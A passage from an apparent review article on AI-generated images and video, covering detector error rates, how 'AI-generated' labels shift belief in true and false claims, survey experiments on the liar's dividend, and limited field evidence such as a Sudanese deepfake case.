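| 90% | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 30% | 55% |

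A detector that has fallen to chance level on a new generator would therefore leave this viewer worse off than having no detector. The kind of error also matters. Kim and colleagues tested 19 vision-language models on their portraits, and Claude Opus 4.8 misclassified 68% of the real photographs as AI-generated, so someone who trusted it would have rejected most of the real photographs.

### What labels do to belief

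A label can describe how content was made or warn that it is misleading. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) similarly distinguishes authentication, which establishes where an item came from, from verification, which checks whether it shows what it is claimed to show. An "AI-generated" label addresses only an item's origin. Neither the label nor its absence shows whether an accompanying claim is true, because people can illustrate a true claim with an AI image and a false one with a genuine photo.

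*Unspectacular Feed* reviews experiments in which AI labels and labels warning of possible harm both reduced belief in misleading posts. AI labels alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. Labels that warned of possible harm, whether or not they also mentioned AI, were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

AI labels can also reduce belief in true content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes research by Altay and Gilardi in which labels lowered trust even in true headlines, because readers assumed AI had written the whole text. Other experiments found no significant effect on credibility. Many of them used volunteers, whose reactions may not be typical, so *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of UK adults. Readers rated an article as less accurate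 when it had an AI label, but the label's other effects were limited.

*Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labels on AI images reduced belief in the false claims those images illustrated, as intended. But participants treated the label as a guide to whether a claim was true, so they also became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. The most worrying result is that they became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, which had no label.

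When platforms fail to label many AI-made files, a missing label is only weak evidence that a file is not AI-made. Suppose 30 of 100 pictures are AI-made and a platform labels 10 of those 30. Of the 90 unlabelled pictures, 20 are still AI-made, so a missing label lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 30% to 22%. A viewer who takes a missing label as proof of authenticity would be wrong about those 20 pictures.

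Lower credibility does not always make a message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Researchers told some participants that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups, perhaps because a good argument does not depend on who wrote it. False footage can also do damage after viewers have stopped believing it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which fact-checks did not fully repair the harm to a politician's reputation.

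Labelled AI content may also make people more doubtful of genuine content. In *Seeing is not believing*, a study with 100 participants, people who first watched clearly labelled AI videos reported more doubt about the human-made videos that followed than a control group did.

### The liar's dividend

Doubt about genuine content can benefit someone who wants to deny real evidence. Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". Unlike a reversal attack, exploiting it takes no technical work, only a claim that the evidence is fake.

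Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether the claim works. Each participant saw a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some participants read the remarks and others watched them on video. Participants then saw either no response or an invented one in which the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents. They said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

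The table shows how much each response increased support compared with silence, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 counts as medium-sized in this field.

| Experiment and response | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021, stressing uncertainty | 0.19 | Not significant |
| February 2021, blaming opponents | 0.15 | Not significant |
| November 2022, stressing uncertainty | 0.24 | Not significant |
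| November 2022, blaming opponents | 0.21 | 0.14 |

In the 2021 text groups, false claims reduced the share of participants who opposed the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. The claims worked on supporters of both parties. Schiff and colleagues think people find video harder to dismiss, but the wording may also have mattered. The politician had to allege a deepfake in the video groups, but only had to call the story false in the text groups.

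The evidence is weaker that the politicians benefited from public worry about misinformation in particular. In a separate experiment with text, claiming misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a simple denial. Politicians may always have gained support by lying about scandals. Claiming misinformation did not reduce trust in the media compared with staying silent.

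*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) did find that politicians can benefit from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. In early 2024, a German sample of 182 people watched genuine footage in which one of two American politicians appeared drunk. The politician then either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Participants rated the politician's leadership 1.1 to 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim than after the apology.

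This conflicts with the earlier video results less than it seems to, because an apology, unlike silence, confirms that the politician was drunk. Greater suspicion that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the advantage, and much of the rest may be a penalty for apologising. However, Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments before today's video generators existed, and people may now more readily believe that a real video is fake.

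### Surveys and real feeds

Survey participants know that they should look for fakes, and usually about half of the items are fake. On a real feed, people scroll quickly, see who posted something and read the comments, and most may never ask whether it is AI. If 1 in 10 videos were AI-made and people judged them as accurately as in Xue and colleagues' study, only about 16% of the videos they called AI would be AI. People also may not act on a stated intention to share or vote, and one exposure to a label or a false denial cannot show the effect of years of exposure.

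There is little field evidence. Schiff and colleagues cite a case in Gabon, where an allegation that a video of the president was a deepfake helped provoke an unsuccessful coup. Such cases show that the accusation can matter, but not how many people it persuades. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) found comments on Sora from users who had at first mistaken AI videos for real footage, but comments cannot show how many viewers never noticed the videos were AI-generated.

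*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines reactions to an AI-generated recording that a news presenter posted in March 2024. The recording purported to show the Sudanese general al-Burhan ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Most commenters distrusted the post, but only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. Commenters mainly judged the recording by its source and by whether it fitted their political views. Some believed it was genuine but still rejected the presenter's interpretation of it.
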